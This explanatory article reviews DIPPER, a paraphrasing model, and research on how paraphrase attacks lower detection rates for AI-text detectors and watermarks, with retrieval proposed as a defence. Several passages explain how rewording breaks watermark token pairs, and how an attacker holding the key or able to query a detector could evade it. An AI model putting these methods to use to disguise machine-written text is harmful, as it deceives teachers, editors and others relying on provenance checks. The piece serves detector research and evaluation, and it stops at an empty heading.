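# DIPPER: how paraphrasing evades AI-text detectors and watermarks, and the retrieval defence

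## What DIPPER is and how it was built

DIPPER, short for "discourse paraphraser", is a language model that rewrites English passages in different words. Researchers built it to test whether the new detectors of AI-generated text would still work after someone reworded the text, a question that came up in early 2023. ChatGPT had come out a few months earlier, and several detectors appeared in response to worries about machine-written homework and fake news. DetectGPT and GPTZero looked for statistical oddities in a text, and OpenAI trained a classifier on human and machine examples. Other researchers proposed a watermark, a statistical pattern that a model puts into its word choices as it writes and that a detector with the key can find later. All of these methods depend on the exact wording, so an attacker might escape them with a paraphrase attack, in which a second model rewrites the text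 and keeps the meaning roughly the same.

In *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) found that one pass through DIPPER, their paraphrasing model, sharply cut detection rates. They proposed a defence in which AI companies store what their models write and search it for matches. Kalpesh Krishna was then a doctoral student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and a part-time student researcher at Google; the other authors were Yixiao Song, Marzena Karpinska, John Wieting and Mohit Iyyer. They also released the full model under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, and the commit history of Hugging Face's *dipper-paraphraser-xxl* (2023) dates the upload to 17 April 2023. Researchers have used DIPPER as a stress test ever since. *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings*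 (2026), for example, includes a trial on 500 DIPPER paraphrases.

### How to score a detector

A detector gives each text a score, and whoever runs it picks a threshold above which a text counts as AI-generated. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of human-written texts that score above the threshold, and the detection rate is the share of AI-generated texts that score above it. Lowering the threshold raises both, so a detection rate means little without its FPR. Researchers often avoid choosing a threshold by reporting AUROC, the probability that the detector scores a random AI-generated text above a random human-written one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

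Krishna and colleagues preferred a fixed false positive rate (FPR) to AUROC, which covers every possible threshold, including many that no university could use. They set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of the human-written texts, then reported the share of AI texts it caught, which their tables call "detection accuracy". They fixed the rate because they believe a detector must almost never flag human writing, and they think even 1% is probably too high in practice. At that rate, a university that checked 10,000 honest essays would wrongly flag 100 of them.

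The choice of metric matters especially for DIPPER. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (Shill and Nandi, 2026) tested nine detectors on AI text before and after a DIPPER rewrite. For Binoculars, a detector that compares a pair of language models, AUROC rose from 0.854 to 0.935, which suggests better detection, yet the detection rate at 1% FPR fell from 74% to 68%. Both can happen because the rewriting made the AI texts' scores more uniform. Texts that used to score low can now score above typical human writing, which raises AUROC, while some of the highest-scoring texts fall below the strict threshold.

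### From translated novels to training pairs

Training a paraphraser requires many pairs of passages that mean the same thing in different words, and paragraph-length pairs are hard to find. DIPPER's came from PAR3, a dataset of literary translations introduced in *Exploring Document-Level Literary Machine Translation with Parallel Paragraphs from World Literature* (Thai, Karpinska and colleagues, 2022), which four of DIPPER's five authors had worked on. PAR3 has at least two published English translations of each of about 121,000 paragraphs, drawn from 118 literary works in 19 languages. Two translations of the same paragraph are in effect paraphrases of each other. In one translation of Gogol's *Dead Souls*, for example, a character says "I saw you from a distance going into the shop", and in another he says "I saw you enter the shop".

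The paired translations can differ in meaning as well as wording. In the same Gogol passage, the speaker asks the listener to drop in at his house in the first translation, but only asks for a minute or two in the second.

Krishna and colleagues turned each pair of translations, call them A and B, into training examples as follows.

1. They matched the sentences of A to the sentences of B. A similarity model scored each possible match, and the Needleman-Wunsch algorithm, a dynamic programming method from 1970 for comparing protein sequences, found the best overall alignment. Matches need not be one to one, since translators merge and split sentences.
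2. They chose a run of sentences from A and took the matching run from B. In their illustration, from Diderot's *The Nun*, sentences 2 and 3 of A correspond to sentences 2, 3 and 4 of B.
3. They shuffled the run from B, here into the order 3, 4, 2, and measured how far it differed from the run in A, both in its words and in their order. These two measurements became the settings L and O.
4. They trained the model to produce A's run when given the values of L and O, the shuffled run from B between two markers, and the rest of A's paragraph on either side.

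Translators mostly keep the author's sentence order, so without shuffling the model would have seen little reordering to learn from. Only the input is shuffled, so the target is always a passage of published prose in its original order.

L, for lexical diversity, is based on word overlap. One of the paper's examples includes the sentence "The crew was unable to regain control". Its paraphrase, "The crew could not regain control", shares four words with it (the, crew, regain, control), out of seven in the original and six in the paraphrase. The F1 score, which combines the two proportions, is 2 × 4 / (7 + 6) = 8/13, or 0.62. The difference is therefore about 38%, which becomes an L of 40 when rounded to steps of 20.

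O measures order diversity with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, computed on the words that the two passages share. Among all pairs of shared words, C is the number that come in the same order in both passages, and D is the number whose order flips. Tau is (C − D) / (C + D), and O is tau rescaled to the same steps from 0 to 100. In the crew example, all six pairs keep their order, so tau is 1 and O is 0. If a passage has two sentences with three shared words each and a paraphrase swaps the sentences, the six pairs within a sentence keep their order and the nine pairs across the sentences flip, so tau drops to −0.2.

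This gave 6.3 million pairs, far more than there were paragraphs, presumably because one paragraph yields many runs. The authors used the pairs to fine-tune T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model from Google that maps one text to another. Training took 6 to 12 hours on 64 of Google's TPUv3 chips. They limited each example to three consecutive sentences because this made the model follow L and O more closely.

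A user sets L and O to control how much the rewrite differs from the original; "60L, 60O" is the strongest combination in the paper. The released model uses similarity codes instead, which are 100 − L and 100 − O. The sample script on the Hugging Face model card does the conversion, but someone who skips the script and enters a lexical code of 20, expecting a light edit, will get a heavy one.

### Why the surrounding text matters

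Most earlier paraphrasers worked on one sentence at a time. Krishna and colleagues surveyed 25 papers on paraphrase generation from 2018 to 2022 and found three whose models could handle more than one sentence and none whose model used the surrounding text when rewriting. This limits an attacker who wants to disguise a whole essay. For example, a model that sees only one sentence cannot safely replace "he" with a name. In a passage about a writer called Churchill, DIPPER swapped the name and the pronoun in several places, and the rater gave it the top score.

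To measure the benefit of context, the researchers trained a second version on the same data without it and had both versions rewrite 1,000 passages by GPT2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from OpenAI. They compared the results by how badly GPT-3.5 predicted each text, a measure called perplexity; lower values usually mean more natural prose. The version with context had the lower perplexity in 58% of cases at 20L, and this share grew with the amount of rewriting, to 71% at 60L, 60O. RankGen, a model that scores how well a continuation fits its prompt, scored it higher in 62% to 66% of cases.

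Rewriting three sentences together also produced lower perplexity than rewriting them one at a time in 71% to 83% of cases. But RankGen scored the three-sentence rewrites higher only 53% to 57% of the time, and the single-sentence rewrites had slightly more word overlap with the prompt at three of the four settings. So the text reads more smoothly when sentences are rewritten together, but it's less clear that it sticks to the topic any better.

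DIPPER's paraphrases lose some quality. They had higher perplexity than the original GPT2-XL text 61% of the time at 20L and 73% at 60L, though the averages were fairly close (11.1 for the original, 12.3 at 60L). *LLM Output Detectability and Task Performance Can be Jointly Optimized*, a 2026 study, found a clearer loss. After DIPPER rewrote texts, they performed worse at their intended tasks in almost every case.

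### Does the meaning survive?

The paper's case rests on the claim that DIPPER preserves meaning, since an attack that garbles the text is not much use. The main evidence is an automatic score called P-SP, which Wieting, Gimpel and colleagues developed in *Paraphrastic Representations at Scale* (2021). Wieting also co-wrote the DIPPER paper. Their encoder turns each word fragment into a vector and averages the vectors over the whole text. The score is the cosine of the angle between the averages for two texts. They trained the vectors on 25.85 million paraphrase pairs, so that true paraphrases would score higher than the most similar-looking non-paraphrases.

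Krishna and colleagues found that pairs of human translations in PAR3 average 0.76 on P-SP, while random pairs of paragraphs from the same book average 0.09. They used 0.76 as the threshold and counted a DIPPER rewrite as preserving the meaning if it scored higher. Between 88% and 99% of the rewrites scored above this threshold, depending on the source model, the task and the settings.

This is decent evidence that the rewrites stay on the same subject and keep most of the content, but weaker evidence that they preserve details. The threshold is the typical similarity between two literary translations, which can differ over what a character is asking for, as the Gogol passage shows. P-SP also uses an average that ignores word order, so it gives "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" a perfect score. It therefore can't distinguish a sensible reordering from a bad one, even though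 order is what the O setting changes.

Similarity scores can also miss small words that change the meaning. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) reports that with a different encoder, SONAR, two long sentences that differed only by "very well" scored 0.96, and negating one of them raised the score to 0.98. Nobody seems to have run that test on P-SP, but a single "not" can hardly shift an average over a whole paragraph.

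Three hired raters, all native English speakers who were teachers or editors, also compared 60 originals with their paraphrases, 20 at each of three values of L, and rated each pair from 1 to 5. A 5 means the two are approximately equivalent, and a 4 means that most of the information survives but some minor factual details differ. The table shows their ratings alongside the P-SP pass rates for GPT2-XL's continuations of Wikipedia text.

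| Setting | Above 0.76 on P-SP | Rated 4 or 5 | Rated 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20L | 99.2% | 95.0% | 63.3% |
| 40L | 98.4% | 78.3% | 45.0% |
| 60L | 96.9% | 70.0% | 28.3% |
| 60L, 60O | 94.3% | no ratings | no ratings |

Overall, 81% of the ratings were 4 or 5, and the paper concludes that DIPPER preserves meaning well. At 20L that seems right. At 60L the raters judged little more than a quarter of the paraphrases fully equivalent to the original, but the P-SP pass rate had barely changed, so the automatic score misses something people notice. The sample is small, and the raters were not very consistent. All three gave the same score to only 28% of the pairs, though they were one point apart on another 60%.

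The bigger gap, in the last row, is that nobody rated the strongest setting (60L, 60O), which produced the paper's headline results, because the study held O at 0 throughout. The only measure of how reordering affects meaning is P-SP, which ignores order.

The raters' comments point to two recurring faults. First, at high L the model rewrites names it should leave alone. In a passage about the video game character Sonic, it changed "Speed Shoes" and "Super Peel Out" to "Speed Boost" and "Super Speed", and one rater gave it a 2 for inventing moves. Second, the model drops content. Sometimes this is harmless, as when a report of a plane crash lost a closing sentence that only repeated what came before. In another case, the original described how the stairway of the Great Pyramid of Cholula was moved and later put back. At 40L, DIPPER left out the stairway, so its paraphrase said that the entire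 pyramid was moved. The paper suggests lowering L to protect names and rewriting shorter stretches to avoid omissions.

The omissions also show up in other researchers' experiments. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, found that DIPPER cut texts of 600 tokens (words or parts of words) to about 500, and texts of 1,000 to about 800. Some of that may be tighter phrasing. The shortening complicates before-and-after comparisons, since most detectors do better with more text. Krishna and colleagues therefore trimmed the original, the paraphrase and the human-written text to the same number of words before running any detector.

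## Watermarks after paraphrasing

In January 2023, John Kirchenbauer and others at the University of Maryland published the watermark that DIPPER attacked. The watermark makes a model slightly favour certain words at each step. Many later watermarks build on this design, and most of the rest use it as a baseline.

### How the green-token watermark works

At each step, a language model scores every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities, and draws the next token. The watermark changes the scores before the model turns them into probabilities.

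1. A keyed function hashes the previous token into a number, which seeds a random number generator.
2. The generator marks a share γ of the vocabulary green (typically a quarter or a half) and the rest red. A different previous token gives a different green list.
3. The software adds a constant, δ, to the score of every green token, and the model draws as usual.

The model will usually still pick a red token if it is much more probable than the alternatives. After "Barack", "Obama" will probably come next whatever its colour. The signal therefore builds up only where several words are plausible. Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested the watermark on different kinds of text and found it weakest on computer code, where syntax allows few choices.

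The detector needs the key but not the model. It rebuilds the green list at each position and counts the green tokens. Someone writing without the key will land on green about γ of the time, so the detector checks whether the count is too high to be chance:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

G is the number of green tokens and T is the text's length in tokens. The numerator is the surplus of green tokens, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the green token count in unwatermarked text. A common cutoff is z = 4, which in theory flags about 3 human texts in 100,000.

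Suppose γ is 0.5 and a watermarked text of 300 tokens has 225 green ones before paraphrasing. The expected number by chance is 150, with a standard deviation of 8.7, so z is 8.7, which is strong evidence of a watermark.

Now a second model rewords the text. It has to be a different model because a rewrite by the watermarked model would be watermarked too. A token's colour depends on the token before it, so the watermark signal is in pairs of neighbouring tokens. Replacing one word breaks two pairs, one with the word before it and one with the word after. DIPPER doesn't have the key, so its new pairs are green only half the time. If a third of the original pairs survive, they supply about 75 green tokens and the other 200 positions supply about 100, for a total of 175. That lowers z to 2.9, which is below the cutoff of 4 but still above the looser cutoff of about 2.3 that corresponds to a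 1% FPR.

Length works in the detector's favour, since the surplus grows in proportion to T but the standard deviation only with its square root. At the same green share, 58%, a text of 1,000 tokens has a z of 5.3. More generally, if a text has a fraction ε more green tokens than chance predicts, the length at which it should reach a given z is

T = z²(1 − γ) / (γε²)

In the example, ε is 1/6, so 576 tokens are enough for a z of 4. If a paraphraser halved the remaining surplus, reaching the same z would take four times as many tokens, or 2,304.

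### What DIPPER did to it

Krishna and colleagues watermarked text from GPT2-XL and Meta's OPT-13B, then ran each passage through DIPPER once. The detection rates below are for 300-token continuations of Wikipedia text, at a 1% false positive rate.

| Setting | GPT2-XL | OPT-13B |
|---|---|---|
| No paraphrase | 100% | 99.9% |
| 20L | 97.1% | 96.2% |
| 40L | 85.8% | 84.8% |
| 60L | 68.9% | 63.7% |
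| 60L, 60O | 57.2% | 52.8% |

Answers to long-form questions gave nearly the same result, with 55.8% and 51.4% detected at the strongest setting. A light rewrite therefore barely reduces detection, while a heavy one hides slightly under half of the texts. The watermark was still the most robust of the five detectors tested. On the same Wikipedia continuations, none of the other four detected more than 29% of the texts after the strongest rewrite.

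The researchers used the first paraphrase DIPPER produced, but an attacker able to query the detector could evade detection more often by generating new paraphrases until one passed. This gives providers a reason to restrict access to their detectors, although doing so makes the detectors less useful to teachers and editors.

### Longer texts and human paraphrasers

Kirchenbauer and colleagues replied a few months later that paraphrasing mostly raises the amount of text a detector needs. They watermarked text from Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and attacked it with DIPPER (at 40L, 40O) and with GPT-3.5. Before the attack, AUROC was above 0.999. Afterwards it stayed above 0.85 at 200 tokens and above 0.9 at 600.

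Most of the apparent improvement from 57% to these figures could come from the metric. If the scores of human and AI texts followed two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.9 would mean a detection rate of only about 30% at 1% FPR. This is a rough estimate, since real scores don't follow those curves exactly. The DIPPER setting was also milder than 60L, 60O. The experiment supports the claim that detection improves with length, but an AUROC of 0.9 is not good enough for accusing a student.

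The same team also asked 14 graduate students to rewrite watermarked answers to remove the watermark while keeping the meaning and length, and offered $100 gift certificates to the three best. The students were better at this than both DIPPER and GPT-3.5, but the detector still reached a z of 4 after about 800 tokens on average, or roughly 500 words. Two students' text was detected after about 250 tokens, while one strong paraphraser didn't submit enough text for a conclusive result.

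Two details make this result less reassuring for someone checking a single short essay. The researchers pooled the passages each student had rewritten, so the 800 tokens could come from several answers. They also doubled δ from 2 to 4 because the signal was otherwise too weak with Vicuna, the model they used here. At that strength, people noticed some loss of quality and preferred the unwatermarked answer in 109 of 177 comparisons.

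All of this assumes that the attacker doesn't know the key. An attacker who did could subtract δ from the green tokens' scores while DIPPER generates the paraphrase, keeping the green count at the level expected by chance. Hashing only one previous token makes the green lists easier to work out without the key, because an observer can collect a lot of output and see which words follow a given word unusually often.

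Hashing more of the preceding tokens hides the watermark's rules better, but in the simplest version, changing any of those tokens breaks the signal. Kirchenbauer and colleagues compromised by hashing each token in a four-token window separately and using only the smallest result as the seed. A paraphraser can then often change one of the four tokens without changing the seed, and if two are removed, the seed stays the same half the time. This version withstood GPT-3.5 paraphrasing better than the original and was harder to reverse-engineer.

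### SynthID on short and long texts

With Google DeepMind's SynthID, the model instead draws several candidate tokens and picks one through a knockout tournament decided by keyed random scores. The detector checks whether a text's tokens score higher than expected by chance. In *BiMark*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared SynthID with the green-token watermark and their own scheme, BiMark, which can also carry a hidden message. They generated text with Llama 3 8B and paraphrased it with DIPPER at 20L, 20O. The table gives detection rates before and after paraphrasing, presumably at the 1% FPR used in the paper's main detection tests.

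| Tokens | Green-token | SynthID | BiMark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 68.9% → 13.1% | 97.3% → 50.0% | 97.9% → 59.9% |
| 100 | 92.5% → 27.4% | 98.0% → 76.1% | 98.4% → 70.9% |
| 200 | 98.1% → 49.4% | 99.5% → 94.8% | 99.8% → 87.3% |
| 300 | 99.8% → 66.5% | 100% → 97.2% | 100% → 98.4% |

DIPPER hardly affects SynthID detection at 300 tokens, but at 50 tokens, about the length of a short social media post, half of the paraphrased texts go undetected.

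The results for each setting alone also fit the explanation that paraphrasing weakens the watermark by breaking token pairs. Moving a phrase breaks pairs only at its edges, while new words break them throughout. At 300 tokens, rewording alone (20L) cut detection of the green-token watermark to 71.2%, while reordering alone (20O) left it at 96.9%.

The green-token watermark did far worse in Feng and colleagues' tests than in the DIPPER paper, where 97.1% of GPT2-XL's texts were still detectable at 20L. Feng and colleagues used a different model and hashed two previous tokens instead of one. Their watermark also seems to have been weaker to begin with, since nearly a third of their unparaphrased 50-token texts went undetected. Detection rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare, even when both used DIPPER at similar settings.

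Watermarking is harder when the watermark has to carry a longer message. *CORE-BREW* (2026) describes one such scheme and tests it against DIPPER on 500-token texts from a small OPT model. The scheme detected 56.7% of the texts in one dataset and 59.8% in another, with a false positive rate below 1%. Its predecessor, BREW, detected 48.5% and 51.5%. Some rival schemes detected almost all the texts, but they also flagged a lot of unwatermarked text, so their high detection rates mean little.

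### Watermarks based on meaning

Paraphrasing changes words but is supposed to preserve meaning, so one remedy is to tie the watermark to meaning. Most such schemes use an embedding model, which gives passages with similar meanings similar vectors. They use the vector of the preceding text in place of the hash. Swapping in a synonym changes the vector only slightly, so the detector can still work out roughly which tokens the watermark favoured.

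DEW, the scheme in *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings*, also uses the meaning of each candidate token. It scrambles the vectors for the context and the candidate with secret random matrices, then raises or lowers the candidate's score according to the cosine similarity of the scrambled vectors. Synonyms therefore get similar adjustments.

The paper's main comparison used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as the paraphraser. On 200-token texts at a nominal 1% false positive rate, the detection rate after paraphrasing was 19.9% for the green-token watermark, 42.3% for SynthID and 54.3% for the stronger version of DEW. ATW, an earlier meaning-based scheme, did best at 64.6%. Basing a watermark on meaning therefore seems to help, but ATW still missed more than a third of the texts.

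These numbers also give context for the BiMark results. SynthID's detection rate at 200 tokens was 94.8% after DIPPER at 20L, 20O, and less than half that after paraphrasing by GPT-4o-mini. The two experiments used different source models, so the paraphraser may not explain the whole gap. I still think 20L, 20O is a mild test, and that a good result on it is little evidence that a watermark would survive a thorough rewrite.

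Scrambling the meanings of the candidate tokens in DEW while keeping the meaning of the context raised detection after paraphrasing from 35.2% to 57.0%, but cut detection after translation into German from 43.8% to 4.3%. This suggests that DEW relies on the context to survive paraphrasing, and that matching the meanings of individual words matters for translation.

ATW's robustness came with slower detection (about 6 seconds per text, compared with 0.02 for SynthID) and higher perplexity (11.1, compared with 6.7). The ranking also depends on which text is used to set the detection thresholds. When they were set on human-written text instead of unwatermarked text from the same model, a third meaning-based scheme, SIR, came first at 1% FPR.

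Reordering causes particular trouble for some older designs. *PASA* (Ai and He, 2026) introduces another watermark based on embeddings and tests it against DIPPER at several order settings. PASA had the highest detection rates at low FPRs in every setting. Under strong reordering, the detection rates of Exp-edit and AWTI, two competitors built to withstand edits, fell to 11.5% and 13.5% at 1% FPR.

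*DenMark* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to diffusion language models, which start from a row of blanks and fill them in any order. A half-finished passage has no settled meaning to score, so the method tries several partial updates, temporarily guesses the remaining blanks, and keeps the update whose completed versions best match the key. As DIPPER's L rose from 20 to 80, detection fell more slowly for DenMark than for four rival watermarks. The paper presents those rivals as token-level schemes, so the result is further evidence for basing watermarks on meaning, but it doesn't show that DenMark beats other meaning-based watermarks.

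*SemField* (2026) introduces another meaning-based watermark and tests it against DIPPER, two other paraphrasers and a rewrite by a general-purpose language model. One of its summary figures averages detection over these four attacks and the untouched text. This average can stay high even when one attack works very well, so the separate DIPPER result is more useful.

### Whether companies use them

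OpenAI built a text watermark but did not release it. In an August 2024 update to a post about identifying AI-generated content, the company said the method was highly accurate and effective even against local changes such as paraphrasing. It said the watermark was less robust to changes across the whole text, such as translation or rewording with another generative model. DIPPER uses this kind of rewording. OpenAI also worried that a watermark could stigmatise people who use AI to help write in a second language.

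Google began watermarking text in its Gemini app with SynthID in 2024. That October, its researchers reported in *Nature* that they had compared watermarked and ordinary text across nearly 20 million Gemini responses and found no meaningful difference in users' quality ratings.

A company can only watermark text its own systems generate. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can usually switch the watermark off, so they don't need a paraphraser to remove it.

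## Detectors that judge the text itself

A teacher or editor usually has only the text and can't tell which model might have produced it or whether that model used a watermark. Many detectors therefore look for signs of machine writing in the text itself. Krishna and colleagues tested four of these against DIPPER: DetectGPT, GPTZero, OpenAI's classifier and RankGen.

### How these detectors work

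Eric Mitchell and others at Stanford University released DetectGPT in January 2023. It detects generated text by testing how small changes to a passage affect the probability a language model assigns to it. A model tends to pick words it considers probable, so changing a few words of its output usually makes the passage less probable according to the same model. People don't choose words this way, so changing a few words of human writing can move the probability up or down.

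1. It computes log p(x), the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the passage x.
2. It blanks out some of the words and has a second model fill the gaps. Repeating this gives k slightly altered versions of the passage, x₁ to xₖ.
3. It computes the log probability of each altered version and subtracts their average from the log probability of the original.

The result is the passage's score:

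d(x) = log p(x) − (1/k) Σ log p(xᵢ)

Suppose a passage by GPT2-XL has a log probability of −800 and its altered versions average −830, giving it a score of 30. A human-written passage of the same length might have a log probability of −1,000, with altered versions averaging −1,005, for a score of 5. The score depends on the size of the drop, not on how probable the passage was to begin with. Unlike most human text, AI text tends to sit near a local peak of the model's probability function.

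DIPPER replaces many of the original model's word choices with its own, which moves the passage away from the probability peak. Further small changes should then lower the passage's probability less, so the detector's score falls.

To build a trained classifier, developers collect examples of human and AI writing and train a model to tell them apart, without specifying which features to use. The classifier doesn't need the probabilities of the model that wrote the text, but it may do badly on writing unlike its training examples. OpenAI built its classifier by fine-tuning a GPT model on text from 34 language models and on human writing from Wikipedia, web pages and its own collection. It withdrew the classifier in July 2023 because of its low accuracy.

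GPTZero, like DetectGPT, relies on statistical irregularities, but its code is closed. RankGen was not designed as a detector. The DIPPER paper included it on the guess that AI text would score lower than human text, and also used it to judge the quality of paraphrases.

### Weak before the attack

The table shows detection rates at a 1% false positive rate, before and after one pass through DIPPER at 60L, 60O. The researchers did not report GPTZero or RankGen results for the question-answering task.

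| Text | DetectGPT | OpenAI's classifier | GPTZero | RankGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, Wikipedia | 70.3% → 4.6% | 21.6% → 14.8% | 13.9% → 1.2% | 13.5% → 28.5% |
| OPT-13B, Wikipedia | 14.3% → 0.3% | 11.3% → 10.0% | 8.7% → 1.0% | 3.2% → 13.5% |
| GPT-3.5, Wikipedia | 2.0% → 0.0% | 30.0% → 15.6% | 7.1% → 1.8% | 1.2% → 7.3% |
| GPT2-XL, answers | 74.9% → 7.6% | 59.2% → 32.7% | – | – |
| OPT-13B, answers | 29.8% → 1.5% | 33.5% → 21.6% | – | – |
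| GPT-3.5, answers | 1.0% → 0.0% | 40.5% → 38.1% | – | – |

The paper's abstract highlights the fall in DetectGPT's detection rate from 70.3% to 4.6%. Light rewriting caused most of that drop. At 20L, which barely affected the watermark, the rate was already down to 28.7%. But these figures are for GPT2-XL, the smallest and oldest of the three models and the only one whose text DetectGPT could detect reliably. DetectGPT caught just 1% or 2% of unparaphrased GPT-3.5 texts, about the same share as it flagged among human texts, so an attacker had little need to paraphrase them.

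Because DetectGPT caught none of GPT-3.5's texts after paraphrasing, Krishna and colleagues also reported its results at a 20% false positive rate. At that setting, paraphrasing lowered its detection rate from 67% to 14% on the answers and from 26.5% to 4.5% on the Wikipedia continuations. Both final rates are below 20%, so DetectGPT flagged the paraphrases less often than human writing. These results come from only 100 answers and 200 continuations. A 20% false positive rate is also too high for schools, because it means flagging one honest essay in five.

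GPTZero's detection rate similarly fell from 13.9% to 1.2%. It had already missed 86% of the AI text before paraphrasing, and afterward it flagged AI text hardly more often than human text. The researchers recommended against using either GPTZero or RankGen as a detector.

OpenAI's classifier was more resistant to paraphrasing, especially on GPT-3.5's answers. Its detection rate on those answers rose to 43.1% after light and medium rewriting, then fell to 38.1% at the strongest setting. The paper's conclusion that paraphrasing significantly lowers detection for every detector except RankGen is too strong for that result. Perhaps the classifier, which was trained on the output of 34 models, could recognise some of DIPPER's writing as AI text too. It still missed about three in five of these answers, with or without paraphrasing.

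RankGen flagged paraphrases more often than originals for all three models. RankGen measures how well a text continues its prompt, and Krishna and colleagues attribute the higher rate to the paraphrases being poorer continuations. So the rise from 13.5% to 28.5% is better evidence that DIPPER lowers text quality than that RankGen can detect AI writing.

### Whose text is a paraphrase?

DetectGPT and watermark detectors test whether a particular model wrote a text. After DIPPER rewrites a text, the wording is DIPPER's, so a detector for GPT2-XL is arguably right not to flag it. Krishna and colleagues raise this objection and grant that it has merit. On this view, detection rates are low because the detectors are specific to one model, as their designers intended.

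They reply that such detectors still need to work on reworded text, because people are likely to edit AI text by hand or with software before using it. Detectors that work on text from any model could in principle cover these cases, but the ones available in 2023 performed too badly to rely on.

This reply is about usefulness, and it is convincing for most uses. A teacher wants to know whether the student wrote the essay, and a second model's paraphrase is still not the student's work. The objection also doesn't apply to GPTZero or OpenAI's classifier, which were meant to flag AI text from any source, including paraphrases from DIPPER, since it is a language model too.

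It is harder to say whether a detector should flag a person's own writing after they run it through DIPPER. The ideas are still theirs, but DIPPER produced much of the wording, so the answer depends on what the rules allow. A school that permits software for polishing prose would want the text to pass, while one that bans all AI writing might not.

### Rewriting the human text too

Most tests of paraphrase attacks rewrite only the AI text and compare it with untouched human writing. In October 2026, Shill and Nandi published a two-sided test, in which DIPPER paraphrases the human texts too. They used 720 AI texts and 1,440 human texts from RAID, a public collection for testing detectors, and set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of the original human texts.

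The nine detectors were Binoculars, three versions of Fast-DetectGPT, Lastde, log-likelihood, log-rank and two trained classifiers. Fast-DetectGPT is a quicker form of DetectGPT that needs only one pass through a scoring model. Lastde treats the probabilities of successive tokens as a time series, while log-likelihood and log-rank are older, simpler measures of how predictable a text is. The classifiers were RADAR, which was trained against a paraphraser, and a RoBERTa model trained to recognise ChatGPT's answers.

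| Detector | AUROC, nothing rewritten | AUROC, AI text rewritten | AUROC, both rewritten | AI text detected | Rewritten human text flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 74% → 68% | 14% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-Neo) | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 69% → 59% | 20% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT2-XL) | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 58% → 53% | 15% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-2) | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 38% → 26% | 7% |
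| Lastde | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 41% → 18% | 1% |
| Log-likelihood | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 21% → 6% | 0% |
| Log-rank | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 23% → 7% | 0% |
| RADAR | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 24% → 21% | 3% |
| RoBERTa | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 23% → 19% | 7% |

When only the AI text was rewritten, AUROC rose for five of the nine detectors, yet all nine caught fewer AI texts at the fixed threshold. An example shows how both can happen. Suppose human texts' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 10, so a threshold of 9.9 flags 1% of them. Of ten AI texts, seven score 12 and three score 3. The detector catches seven, and AUROC is 0.79 because the other three score higher than only 30% of human texts. If rewriting changes six of the ten scores to 10 and the other four to 9.5, the detector catches only six, but AUROC rises to 0.98 because even the texts it misses score higher than 95% of human texts.

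The last column of the table may explain why AUROC rises for the low-scoring detectors. Binoculars flagged 14% of the human texts after DIPPER had rewritten them, compared with 1% of the originals. The five detectors whose AUROC rose each flagged at least 7% of the rewritten human texts, while the other four flagged at most 3%. Shill and Nandi conclude that the paraphraser leaves its own signature on a text, and that some detectors pick it up whoever wrote the original. When both the human and AI texts carry the signature, it no longer helps to separate them, and AUROC falls below its starting value for all nine detectors. The drop is statistically significant for eight.

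Another of their experiments suggests that rewriting blurs the difference between human and AI text. They paraphrased every document before scoring it, hoping to undo an attacker's changes. They made five paraphrases each of 100 human and 100 AI texts and scored them with Fast-DetectGPT. The average gap between the two groups' scores shrank from 4.80 to 1.18, and AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.81. In this trial, though, the human texts' scores moved down, away from the AI end of the scale. So rewriting doesn't always make human text look more like AI text, even if it consistently makes the two harder to tell apart.

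Shill and Nandi treat the flagged human texts as false accusations. That is fair when someone has used software to tidy their own prose, though a detector that flags DIPPER's wording correctly identifies machine-written text. A Binoculars flag on a reworded essay is still weak evidence that AI wrote the original.

They also argue that DIPPER no longer evades most detectors. That is reasonable for Binoculars and the two stronger versions of Fast-DetectGPT, which lost only 5 to 10 percentage points, whereas DetectGPT lost 66 on GPT2-XL's Wikipedia text in 2023. It is less accurate for Lastde and the two simpler measures, which each lost more than half of their detections.

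All of the texts date from 2024 or earlier, and results depend heavily on which model wrote them. Before any paraphrasing, Binoculars separated ChatGPT's text from human writing perfectly, but its AUROC was 0.43, worse than chance, on randomly sampled text from MPT, an older open model. Newer models could change the results. The detectors were all publicly available, so the results don't show how current commercial services, including GPTZero, handle DIPPER's text.

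Other paraphrasers can produce the same split between AUROC and detection at a strict threshold. In *Adversarial Paraphrasing*, Cheng, Sadasivan and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3 8B reword 2,000 AI texts with a plain instruction, and compared them with 2,000 untouched human texts. Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC rose from 0.67 to 0.87, but its detection rate at 1% FPR hardly moved, from 32.3% to 32.6%. (The abstract gives a rise of about 15%, which doesn't match the results table.) RADAR's AUROC rose from 0.77 to 0.88, and its detection rate from 12.4% to 14.0%. Plain paraphrasing can therefore make AI text slightly easier to catch for some detectors, but the detection rate of MAGE, a classifier trained on text from many sources, fell from 76.8% to 61.6%.

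Rewriters built specifically for evasion still defeat detectors, as both Shill and Nandi and Cheng and colleagues report.

### Training with paraphrases in mind

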